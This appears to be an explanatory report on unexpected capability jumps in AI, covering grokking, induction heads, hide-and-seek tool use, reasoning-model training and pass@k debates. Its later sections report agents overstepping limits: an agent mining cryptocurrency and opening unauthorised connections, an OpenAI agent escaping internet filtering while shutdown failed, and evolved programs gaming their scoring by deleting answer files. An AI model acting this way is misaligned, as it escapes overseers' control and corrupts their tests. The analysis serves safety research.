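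They checked this account by altering the network's output. Removing any one of the key frequencies made the errors considerably larger. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. This is much better evidence than a resemblance between the network's activity and a sine wave, because the researchers intervened and got the result their explanation implied.

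### What changed before the accuracy did

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was in place at each saved checkpoint. Their restricted loss is the network's error when they keep only the key frequencies, which indicates how well the rotation method works by itself. Their excluded loss is the error on the training problems when they remove those frequencies, which indicates how well the network does from memory.

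| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary test results | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Error falls on training pairs, stays high on unseen pairs | Key frequencies not yet in use |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Almost no change | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Error on unseen pairs suddenly drops | Memorised answers fade away |

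For 8,000 epochs, the network steadily built the method it later used, but someone watching only the test results would have concluded that nothing was happening. The test results improved when the memorised answers stopped interfering. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks all the network's connections. The rule favours the rotation method because that method needs smaller connections than a memorised table does. Without weight decay or a similar rule, their networks did not grok.

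Grokking requires many passes over the same few examples, whereas a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, found hidden preparation without this repetition. They trained networks on ten tasks, including binary addition and finding the shortest path through a graph, and showed the networks each example at most once. In six of the tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly as training computation increased, then fell rapidly.

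Naidu and colleagues looked for intermediate results that a textbook method for the task would use, such as the carried digit in addition. Some were present in the network's internal activity before the loss fell. When the researchers erased the carry signal from a network that had mastered 16-digit binary addition, its loss rose from less than a billionth to about 0.03, while erasing a random signal made almost no difference. But erasing another of these signals, the next digit of the first number, had no effect in the same task. A network can evidently contain information it doesn't use, so detecting a component of an ability is weaker evidence than removing it and seeing the ability fail.

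### Induction heads

Induction heads are closer to the by-product abilities of large language models, because they arise in networks trained only to predict text. An attention head is a part of a language model that uses information from earlier words to help predict the next one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers work together to predict the next word. The first head attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "sat" carries the record "cat". At the second "cat", the other head finds the word with the record "cat", which is "sat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The same procedure then gives "on", "the" and "mat". It also works on random sequences the model has never seen, so the model has learned a general procedure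 rather than a set of familiar phrases.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked 34 models through training to see when induction heads form. They also measured learning from context, meaning how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage was below 0.15 units of loss until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. This means the correct token went from at most 16% more probable at position 500 than at position 50 to about 49% more probable. Induction heads formed in the same interval, which for large models came only 1–2% of the way through training.

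Induction heads and the gain could have appeared together because of some other cause, so Olsson and colleagues tested the link in other ways. One-layer models can't form induction heads, which need two attention heads in sequence, and these models never gained much ability to learn from context. The researchers then changed the design so that a single head could match on the previous word. With this change, one-layer models showed the gain, and deeper models showed it earlier. Finally, the researchers switched off induction heads in small trained models. In those with only attention layers, almost all learning from context disappeared.

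For small models, this is strong evidence that induction heads produce the gain. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues did not switch off any heads. They showed only that the heads and the gain appeared at about the same time, based on about 15 checkpoints per model. They point out that the models might have learned to combine layers in general at that point, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together.

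This transition was also unusually easy to notice because it produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Olsson and colleagues expect that the effect of an ability such as arithmetic would be tiny on the same curve. The timing may also be partly predictable. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make the wait about four times as long.

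### Identical training runs with different results

Chance affects whether and when a small language model gains an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a public family of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting connections and other chance elements of training.

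One task was to complete a repeated string. During a run, the model's probability for the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is continuous, so strict scoring can't explain the jump. The jump came at a different point in each run, and some runs of the smaller models never had one. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and at 160 and 410 million parameters all ten runs succeeded.

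Baherwani and colleagues also traced the jump to its cause. They took the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier token, from the first checkpoint that could do the task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain. The earlier checkpoint could already do most of the necessary processing, but its heads were drawing on the wrong tokens.

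Zhao and colleagues, whose clusters of success and failure came up earlier, did repeated runs on a larger scale. In one experiment they trained networks from 200 random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. In another they took Qwen2.5, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on news articles and exam questions. They did this 80 times. Some copies scored close to 0% on the MMLU exam because they had not learned to give a valid answer, while others scored 25%, the level expected from guessing, or higher. Copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter version all scored around 25% or higher.

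The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the exam instead of accuracy, but loss on the training text had a smooth distribution with a single peak across the 80 copies. A developer who watched only the training loss could not have told which copies had failed.

A forecast for a single large run can therefore give only a probability. Suppose that 20% of runs at one size gain an ability and 60% do at the next size up. With one run at each size, the chance that the smaller model fails to gain it and the larger one succeeds is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, and the developer would probably call that a jump. The chance of success has only tripled, but the new model does have an ability that the old one lacks. For the same reason, a test showing that one model lacks a dangerous ability is weak evidence that a second model trained by the same recipe lacks it too.

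The random seed matters less when a model is well above the size at which an ability becomes learnable, as with the larger Pythia models. However, forecasters are mostly interested in abilities that the latest model just failed to show, and the seed is most likely to affect those.

### From small networks to large ones

The overall loss of large models usually falls smoothly, even though small networks can gain abilities suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how both can be true. They trained a network on 500 versions of a puzzle, some far more common than others. In each version, the network had to tell whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. The network learned each version abruptly but at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

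In their theory, the k-th most common skill is useful with probability proportional to 1/k^(α+1), so a model that has learned the n most common skills has a remaining loss proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 0.4, as in their experiment, learning the 101st skill reduces the remaining loss by only 0.4%, even if the model goes from complete failure to complete success on that skill.

Real language fits this picture only partly. Michaud and colleagues examined individual tokens in Pythia models of up to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes, presumably because predicting them takes many skills. Even the abrupt cases are ambiguous, because a sudden gain on a task could come from one reusable computation or from several partial ones, as *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out.

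The same averaging should apply to broad abilities. If an ability consists of 100 small skills, and each run has an independent 60% chance of learning each one, most runs will learn between 50 and 70 of them, so the seed will matter little. Baherwani and colleagues found some averaging even within a single task, since the jump came at different times for different examples. A broad ability is therefore more likely to jump if its parts depend on one another, for instance if the last part a model learns makes the rest usable. The experiment with transplanted attention patterns shows that this can happen for a simple task, but not how common it is for complicated ones. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

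Internal measures also seem unlikely to warn developers of large models. Nanda and colleagues defined theirs using the key frequencies of the finished network, so they could not have calculated them beforehand, and they could not predict when the drop would come. A measure designed for one task can fail even on a closely related one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes how networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use a much messier method than those that add, because they had been analysed with mathematics suited to addition. The right transformation showed that the network was converting multiplication into addition. Training choices also matter. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same sums.

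Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, used a method that doesn't require choosing a skill in advance. They separated changes in each example's loss by the direction in which the network's connections were moving, then grouped examples whose changes happened at the same time. In a network learning three-digit addition, one group consisted almost entirely of sums that required carrying, although the method was given no information about carrying. Grouping by ordinary loss did not find this skill. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that matched points of English grammar.

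This method comes closer to what a developer would need, but it analyzes a training run after it has finished, and people still have to work out what the examples in each group have in common. It also requires frequent checkpoints and calculations that may take too much computing power for large models. A developer who wants to know whether a model in training is about to learn to break into software has no finished network to work back from and no textbook list of intermediate results to look for.

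## Hide-and-seek agents that learned to use tools

In 2019, OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned to build shelters out of boxes and use ramps to climb over walls, although OpenAI had not rewarded them for doing either. This is the clearest early example of an instrumental ability, one that a system learns because it helps reach some other goal.

### The game and its reward

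OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* describes a game between two teams, hiders and seekers, in a simulated space with fixed walls and loose objects such as boxes and ramps. Agents can move around, grab objects and lock them in place. At the start of each game the seekers can't move, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange objects. From then on, each hider receives +1 while all the hiders are out of sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose points for going too far outside the play area.

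The reward depends on whether seekers can see the hiders, not on what anyone does with a box or a ramp. A hider in a perfect shelter earns the same reward as one standing behind a wall, as long as no seeker can see either.

Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six stages. The counts below are approximate totals from the start of training.

| Strategy | Team | Games before it appeared |
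|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | Both | Fewer than 25 million |
| Blocking openings with boxes to make a shelter | Hiders | 25 million |
| Moving a ramp to the shelter and climbing over | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away during the head start | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding to the shelter on top of a box | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the spare boxes as well | Hiders | More than 380 million |

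Riding on a box, which the researchers called box surfing, relied on a quirk of the simulation. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when an agent was standing on a box and holding it, so the box moved too. A seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it across the floor to look into the shelter.

Packt Hub, a technology site, lists other exploits from the experiment. Hiders learned to push ramps out of the play area by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

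According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted chasing, hiding and even fort building, but not box surfing. They did not directly reward either forts or box surfing. Not all of this was accidental, however, because OpenAI supplied boxes and ramps that the agents could grab and lock, and wanted to see whether competition would produce complex behaviour. The agents had to learn for themselves how to use the objects.

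Nobody can convert these gains into months of progress, because there was no earlier trend on the same measure. But as with grokking, a long quiet period was misleading. A new strategy appeared at about 380 million games, after none had appeared since about 110 million.

### Why new strategies kept appearing

At first, a ramp is no use to a seeker, because the seeker can find hiders by walking around. Once the hiders have a good shelter, a seeker that only walks around gets a reward of −1 for most of the game, and using a ramp can change that to +1. An ordinary shelter is then a poor defence, so hiders benefit from locking the ramps first. Each team's new strategy changes the problem facing the other, although the rules and the reward stay the same. OpenAI calls this an autocurriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard problems that arises from the competition.

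The researchers also trained agents without the competition, rewarding them instead for exploring situations they had seldom been in before. These agents moved objects around in a seemingly undirected way and did not build shelters. The more detail the researchers included in their definition of a new situation, the less meaningful the agents' use of objects became. At least with this method, exploration was not enough without a reason to use the objects in a particular way.

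### How far the skills transferred

OpenAI tested whether the agents had learned anything general by training them further on each of several new tasks with the same kinds of objects. It compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents previously rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did better on many of the tasks, but they did not score drastically higher or learn drastically faster.

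The agents' tool use was narrower than a person's. They could move boxes precisely enough to build a shelter, but even after a small amount of further training they could not apply that skill in other contexts. A person who can stack crates to see over a fence can also stack them to change a light bulb. OpenAI suspects that the network had learned the skill in a form that was hard to separate from the rest of the game.

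### Flaws found by simulated evolution

Researchers who use simulated evolution had seen unrewarded exploits long before 2019. In simulated evolution, a program makes many slightly altered copies of a design, scores each one, and copies the best again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of searches that gave unexpected results.

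In the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated motion in short steps and simplified the motion within each step. This worked well at ordinary speeds, but the errors grew when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors gave them free energy that moved them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

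In 1997 Robert Feldt used the same approach to design a controller that would bring aircraft to a quick but gentle stop when they landed on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The controllers were applying a force too large for the computer to store. Such a number can roll over to zero, like a car's mileage counter passing its last digit, and the simulator then recorded a landing with no strain on the plane or the pilot.

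A third case involved software that repairs other software. The researchers scored each candidate program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in a set of files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring software gave every candidate full marks. On a chart of test scores, this would have looked like a dramatic capability jump.

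These exploits were all much narrower than the skills the researchers wanted. Twitching works only in a simulator with that particular error, and it stopped being useful when Sims fixed it. We also can't estimate how common such results are from the collection, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers specifically for surprising stories, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues warn that readers will probably find the results more predictable in hindsight than they were at the time.

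### The argument from useful means

Boxes are useful in hide-and-seek, but some means might be useful for almost anything. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced systems with very different goals would try to protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed, and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, named a similar idea the instrumental convergence thesis. The argument can be set out as four premises:

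1. A system has a goal and chooses its actions by how much it expects them to help.
2. Some means, such as money, computing power or simply staying switched on, help with a wide range of goals.
3. The system is capable enough to recognise these means and use them.
4. The means are worth their cost, including the risk that somebody notices and stops the system.

If all four hold, systems built for quite different purposes will tend to pursue the same means. According to an explanation of the thesis published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, this would make their behaviour slightly more predictable. A developer could use the list of generally useful means as a list of abilities to test for, even if training didn't aim at any of them.

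Critics have questioned several of the premises. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, criticizes the idea that existing AI systems are goal seekers for which the end always justifies the means, using a chess computer as an example. This is a good example against the first premise, because an ordinary chess program chooses among legal moves and doesn't consider acquiring more computing power, however much that would help it win. The objection is weaker for an agent with a command line, which can do far more than its task requires.

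The second premise has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. This only slightly weakens the argument, which is about a wide range of goals rather than all of them.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a more serious objection in *Instrumental Convergence?* He considers a highly intelligent agent about whose desires we know nothing, and asks which choices rationality alone would make more likely. He finds that it makes some choices more likely, including those that leave more options open. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room where the agent can choose among three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will choose the second door three times out of four. But Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement,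 and he concludes that the biases he does find support predictions of catastrophe weakly at best.

His result depends on treating all possible desires alike. But developers do not choose goals at random, and they give agents tasks for which computing power and access to information are often useful. For such agents, it is better to ask whether a particular means helps with a particular task than whether it would help with most conceivable goals.

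### Why a useful ability may never appear

The argument is mostly about propensity. Its third premise assumes capability, and Bostrom likewise limits his thesis to agents with enough intelligence. To predict an unintended capability jump, we would need a further premise that training will produce the skills these means require. The usefulness of an ability does not show that training will produce it.

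The hide-and-seek experiment provides direct evidence of the gap. OpenAI trained agents with different batch sizes, meaning different amounts of experience for each adjustment to the network. The hiders learned to lock the ramps with batches of 32,000 or more, but with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 they never reached that stage in the number of games allowed. Every run had the same rules and the same possible winning strategies.

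Training is more likely to produce a useful ability when the system has enough trials to come across it, gets some reward for partial success, and is in an environment where the behaviour is possible.

Suppose an exploit takes five steps, and an agent acting at random has a 1% chance of getting each one right. If the reward comes only at the end, the chance of success in one game is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. In 380 million games, the chance of even one success would be about 4%. Now suppose the agent receives some reward for each new step and learns each step after one success. It needs about 100 games per step, or 500 in all. This is a simplification, since real agents need many successes to learn a step, but it shows why partial reward can matter more than a very large number of trials.

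The game rewarded partial success. A crude shelter that blocked the seekers' view for a few moments earned the hiders a little more reward than no shelter, so they could improve it gradually. The environment also mattered, since agents could learn box surfing only because the simulator let them move a box while standing on it.

The hide-and-seek agents had to discover each strategy by trial and error, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about computer networks, money and ways around security rules. If it tries a useful but unrequested action once in 10,000 attempts, reinforcement learning can begin to reward that action almost immediately. This makes instrumental behaviour easier to produce, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the agent learned a new skill during reinforcement learning or learned to use one it already had. It is similarly unclear whether models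 that cheat on coding tests become better hackers by doing so.

### Unrequested activity by language-model agents

The best-known example is from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the team's work on ROME, an agent that mainly does software tasks. One morning, a firewall on Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

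The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which an agent was running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the actions itself and had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The team reports that none of this was in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

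Press accounts, including Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), attributed the activity to ROME during training. The team's own account is less clear, and the agent may instead have been one of the models that generated example sessions for ROME to learn from. The team reports the activity in its discussion of preparing training data, when it used several language models to generate these sessions, but it also refers to reinforcement learning and the logs from it.

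Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the incident to warnings about convergent goals. The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training, but gives no evidence that mining helped the agent do anything. Money is useful for many goals, but an agent repairing code has no obvious way to spend it. The agent might also have started mining without any further purpose because its training data contained a lot about mining, or the reward might have accidentally encouraged it. The account includes no logs or count of incidents that would help decide between these explanations.

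The case is also weak evidence of a capability jump. The team trained ROME to run commands and write code, and it completed 24.72% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of this kind of work. Starting a mining program or opening a connection is among the skills such training aims to teach. The team was surprised that ROME did these things unasked, which is a matter of propensity rather than capability.

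A more recent case better fits the argument from useful means. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the agent had found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline, and that the system for shutting it down failed. A chatbot can answer questions, so access to one, unlike mined cryptocurrency, could plausibly help an agent with almost any task. As in the intrusion at Hugging Face two months earlier, the agent used a route that the developers had left open.

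Finding that gap took some technical skill, and the hide-and-seek agents had no comparable skill until training produced it. But a single escape can't show whether the OpenAI model learned the skill during the run or already had it from earlier training. OpenAI could test this by putting checkpoints from before and during the run in the same sealed environment, telling each to escape, and comparing how often they succeed.

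## Abilities released without a larger model

Some of the largest gains of recent years came from changing how people prompt a model, how developers train it after pretraining, or how long it may work on a problem, none of which needs a larger network. These gains raise the same question of whether a model learned a new skill or only began to use an old one. They matter for safety because somebody may find a way to get far more out of a model after its developer has tested it, judged it safe and released it.

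### Prompts that ask for the steps

Few-shot prompts usually showed a model only questions and answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the reasoning to each example. One question asks how many tennis balls a man has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The example answer explains that the cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, instead of giving only 11.

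Eight such examples raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model from 18% to 57% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, with no change to the network. Wei and colleagues also investigated why the method worked. When they had the model write a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, it did about as well as with ordinary prompts. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. The written steps seem to matter because the model produces one token at a time and can use what it has already written.

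The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than they had without them. The ability therefore emerged with scale, and the large models already had it before it was elicited.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got a similar effect without any examples by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 model. After the model wrote its reasoning, they prompted it again for the final answer, using either wording suited to the test (such as asking for a number) or the same wording every time. Here are the scores without and with the added sentence.

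| Test | Request suited to the test | Standard request |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (word problems with several steps) | 17.7% → 78.7% | 22.7% → 79.3% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% → 40.7% | 12.5% → 40.5% |
| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up?) | 12.8% → 91.4% | 53.8% → 87.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no general knowledge) | 12.7% → 54.8% | 54.3% → 52.3% |

The gain is large on both mathematics tests, whichever request the researchers used. On StrategyQA, changing the request turns a gain of 42 points into a loss of 2. A score of 12.7% on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, so the model was probably failing to give a usable answer rather than getting the questions wrong. A big improvement from a new prompt can therefore come from fixing a badly designed test.

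Neither group trained the models further, so the models must already have had the mathematical ability. Someone who tested text-davinci-002 only with direct questions would have measured a MultiArith score less than a quarter of the one it could reach with one extra sentence in the prompt.

### Rewarding correct answers

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and which developers train to do this well. OpenAI described the training of its model o1 only in outline, but the Chinese company DeepSeek gave details of its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a pretrained network, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and produced a model called R1-Zero by repeating these steps:

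1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems in mathematics, programming or logic. Each attempt contains some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program checks the answers. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the code against a set of tests. A correct answer earns reward, as does putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Nothing scores the quality of the reasoning.
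3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem and divides the difference by the standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the network to make the text of above-average attempts more probable and the text of below-average attempts less probable. A penalty keeps the network from moving too far from a recent version of itself.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The rewards average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.7 and each wrong one scores −0.6. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

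The score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 rounds of training. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the same competition's problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. The DeepSeek comparison is cleaner because it follows one network through training.

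Both companies were trying to improve mathematics and programming, so these large gains were intended. R1-Zero's ways of solving problems were less planned. DeepSeek did not teach it to check its work or try another approach, but it did both more often as training went on, and at one point its use of the word "wait" while reconsidering a solution suddenly increased. Checking helps to earn the reward, much as building a shelter did in hide-and-seek. However, DeepSeek's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it probably included many examples of such reasoning.

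It is harder to say how far the gains spread beyond what developers trained. R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek trained the finished R1 model in several stages, and the stage focused on reasoning raised the AIME score from 59% to 74% but had mixed effects on two tests of general helpfulness. AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8, while ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. These scores reached 87.6 and 92.3 only after DeepSeek added training aimed at such tasks.

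o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam, which looks like a wide spread. On a harder set of science questions, its score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. OpenAI did not list the problems it trained on, so outsiders can't tell which of these subjects were untrained. People who compared answers preferred an early version of o1 for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

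*DeepSeek-R1* also warns of an unwanted side effect of the model's better reasoning. If someone tricks the model into answering a harmful request, the resulting plan can be more workable.

### Faster progress from late 2024

Reasoning models also sped up progress on broader measures. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. DeepSeek built two of the models on the index, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, on the same pretrained network. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. The difference equals about 13 months of progress at the slower rate, or nearly 6 at the faster one, though the two scores are uncertain enough that the gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points.

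Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such a change of pace had happened by fitting several curves to past results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described these three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

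On the fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts on this test and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The test also had only about a year of earlier data, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, which companies had targeted and where a program can check the answers. These results are weak evidence of a general acceleration, and even weaker evidence of an acceleration in abilities that nobody trained.

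The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. Companies began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing time per question in the same few months, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the change in its index came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released. Such dates are imprecise, but some of the acceleration may have had other causes.

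### Does the training create ability or bring it out?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a pretrained model could already do, developers might find dangerous abilities before this training begins. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that premise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

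Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem 2% of the time. In 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or more than 99%. If training raises the 2% to 60%, the model becomes 30 times as likely to succeed on one attempt (pass@1), but its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) hardly changes. A large rise in pass@1 with no rise in pass@256 therefore suggests that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

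Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the pretrained models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. In another experiment, training raised success on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Training apparently concentrates a model on the approaches that most often earn reward, and the model loses rarer ones that a few problems need.

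A model given hundreds of attempts can guess a numerical answer correctly. Yue and colleagues read the pretrained model's reasoning on the AIME problems it seldom solved. Five of the six problems they could judge had at least one valid solution. The sample is small, but the results for programming were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

The training method gives a reason to expect this result, since a model learns nothing from a problem on which all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that avoids this limit. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in its allowed attempts, and trained it on worked solutions from a teacher model. Reinforcement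 learning followed. Across five models, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average, while the other version raised it by 9.8. So the models could learn to solve new problems, but they got the missing ideas from a teacher.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) summarises further supporting work. In one count, the problems a model could solve only after training made up between 0% and 1% of those on two mathematics tests, with up to 1,024 attempts allowed. Other researchers reproduced much of the improvement with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. Such rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the model must have known it already. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which training shifts probability between solution strategies, which improves results on single attempts but worsens them over many. But the account assumes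 a fixed set of strategies, so it can't rule out that real training adds new ones.

Several replies dispute the evidence or its meaning. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) re-examined nine public trained models, including four that others had cited as main evidence. It counted a trained model as overtaken only if the model was significantly ahead at a small number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger number. Only one model narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for multiple comparisons. This weakens the claim that training makes models lose abilities, but it is little evidence that they gain new ones.

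*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that standard, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its pretrained version at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This suggests that some of the pretrained model's successes after many attempts were lucky answers that followed bad reasoning.

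Another reply is that new abilities can come from improving old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple steps lets a model build long solutions that it could not produce before. The earlier formula for tasks with many steps shows why this is plausible. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes the long task 36% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but 256 samples from the pretrained model would almost certainly not have included a complete solution.

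The clearest example of training expanding the range of problems a model can solve is in *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on writing precise, checkable statements of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, a model solved 96.3% of 300 problems within 256 attempts, against 85.7% for the version it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting version didn't, and missed one that the starting version solved. The gap was still narrowing as attempts increased, so the starting version might have solved some of the 33 given thousands of attempts. *AuXSpec* also cites an earlier report that long training expands the range most where the starting model is weak.

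Overall, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view for short training runs in well-practised fields such as school mathematics, but it is much less clear for long training runs and unfamiliar tasks. These experiments used openly available models with at most 32 billion parameters, while leading companies train far larger ones. *What Outcome RL Buys* also describes the existing evidence as observational, because nobody has supplied a model with a missing piece of knowledge and tested whether reinforcement learning then teaches the skill.

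How much the dispute matters in practice depends on whether a user can check the result. An attacker who can automatically test whether an exploit works could use a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts. Someone following instructions for a dangerous experiment can't try 50 versions and keep the one that works. For that person, a rise in the success rate from 2% to 60% is effectively a new ability, even if the pretrained model technically had it.

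### More computing time

One way to use more computing time on a finished model is to let it make more attempts at each problem. OpenAI tested a version of o1, trained further in programming, on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allowed, and 362 points with 10,000 submissions per problem, which was above the threshold for a gold medal.

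Letting a model write more in a single attempt can also help. Accuracy and answer length both jumped during R1-Zero's training when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from about 33,000 tokens to 66,000. The higher limit is a simple explanation for a jump that might otherwise look like a sudden discovery by the model.

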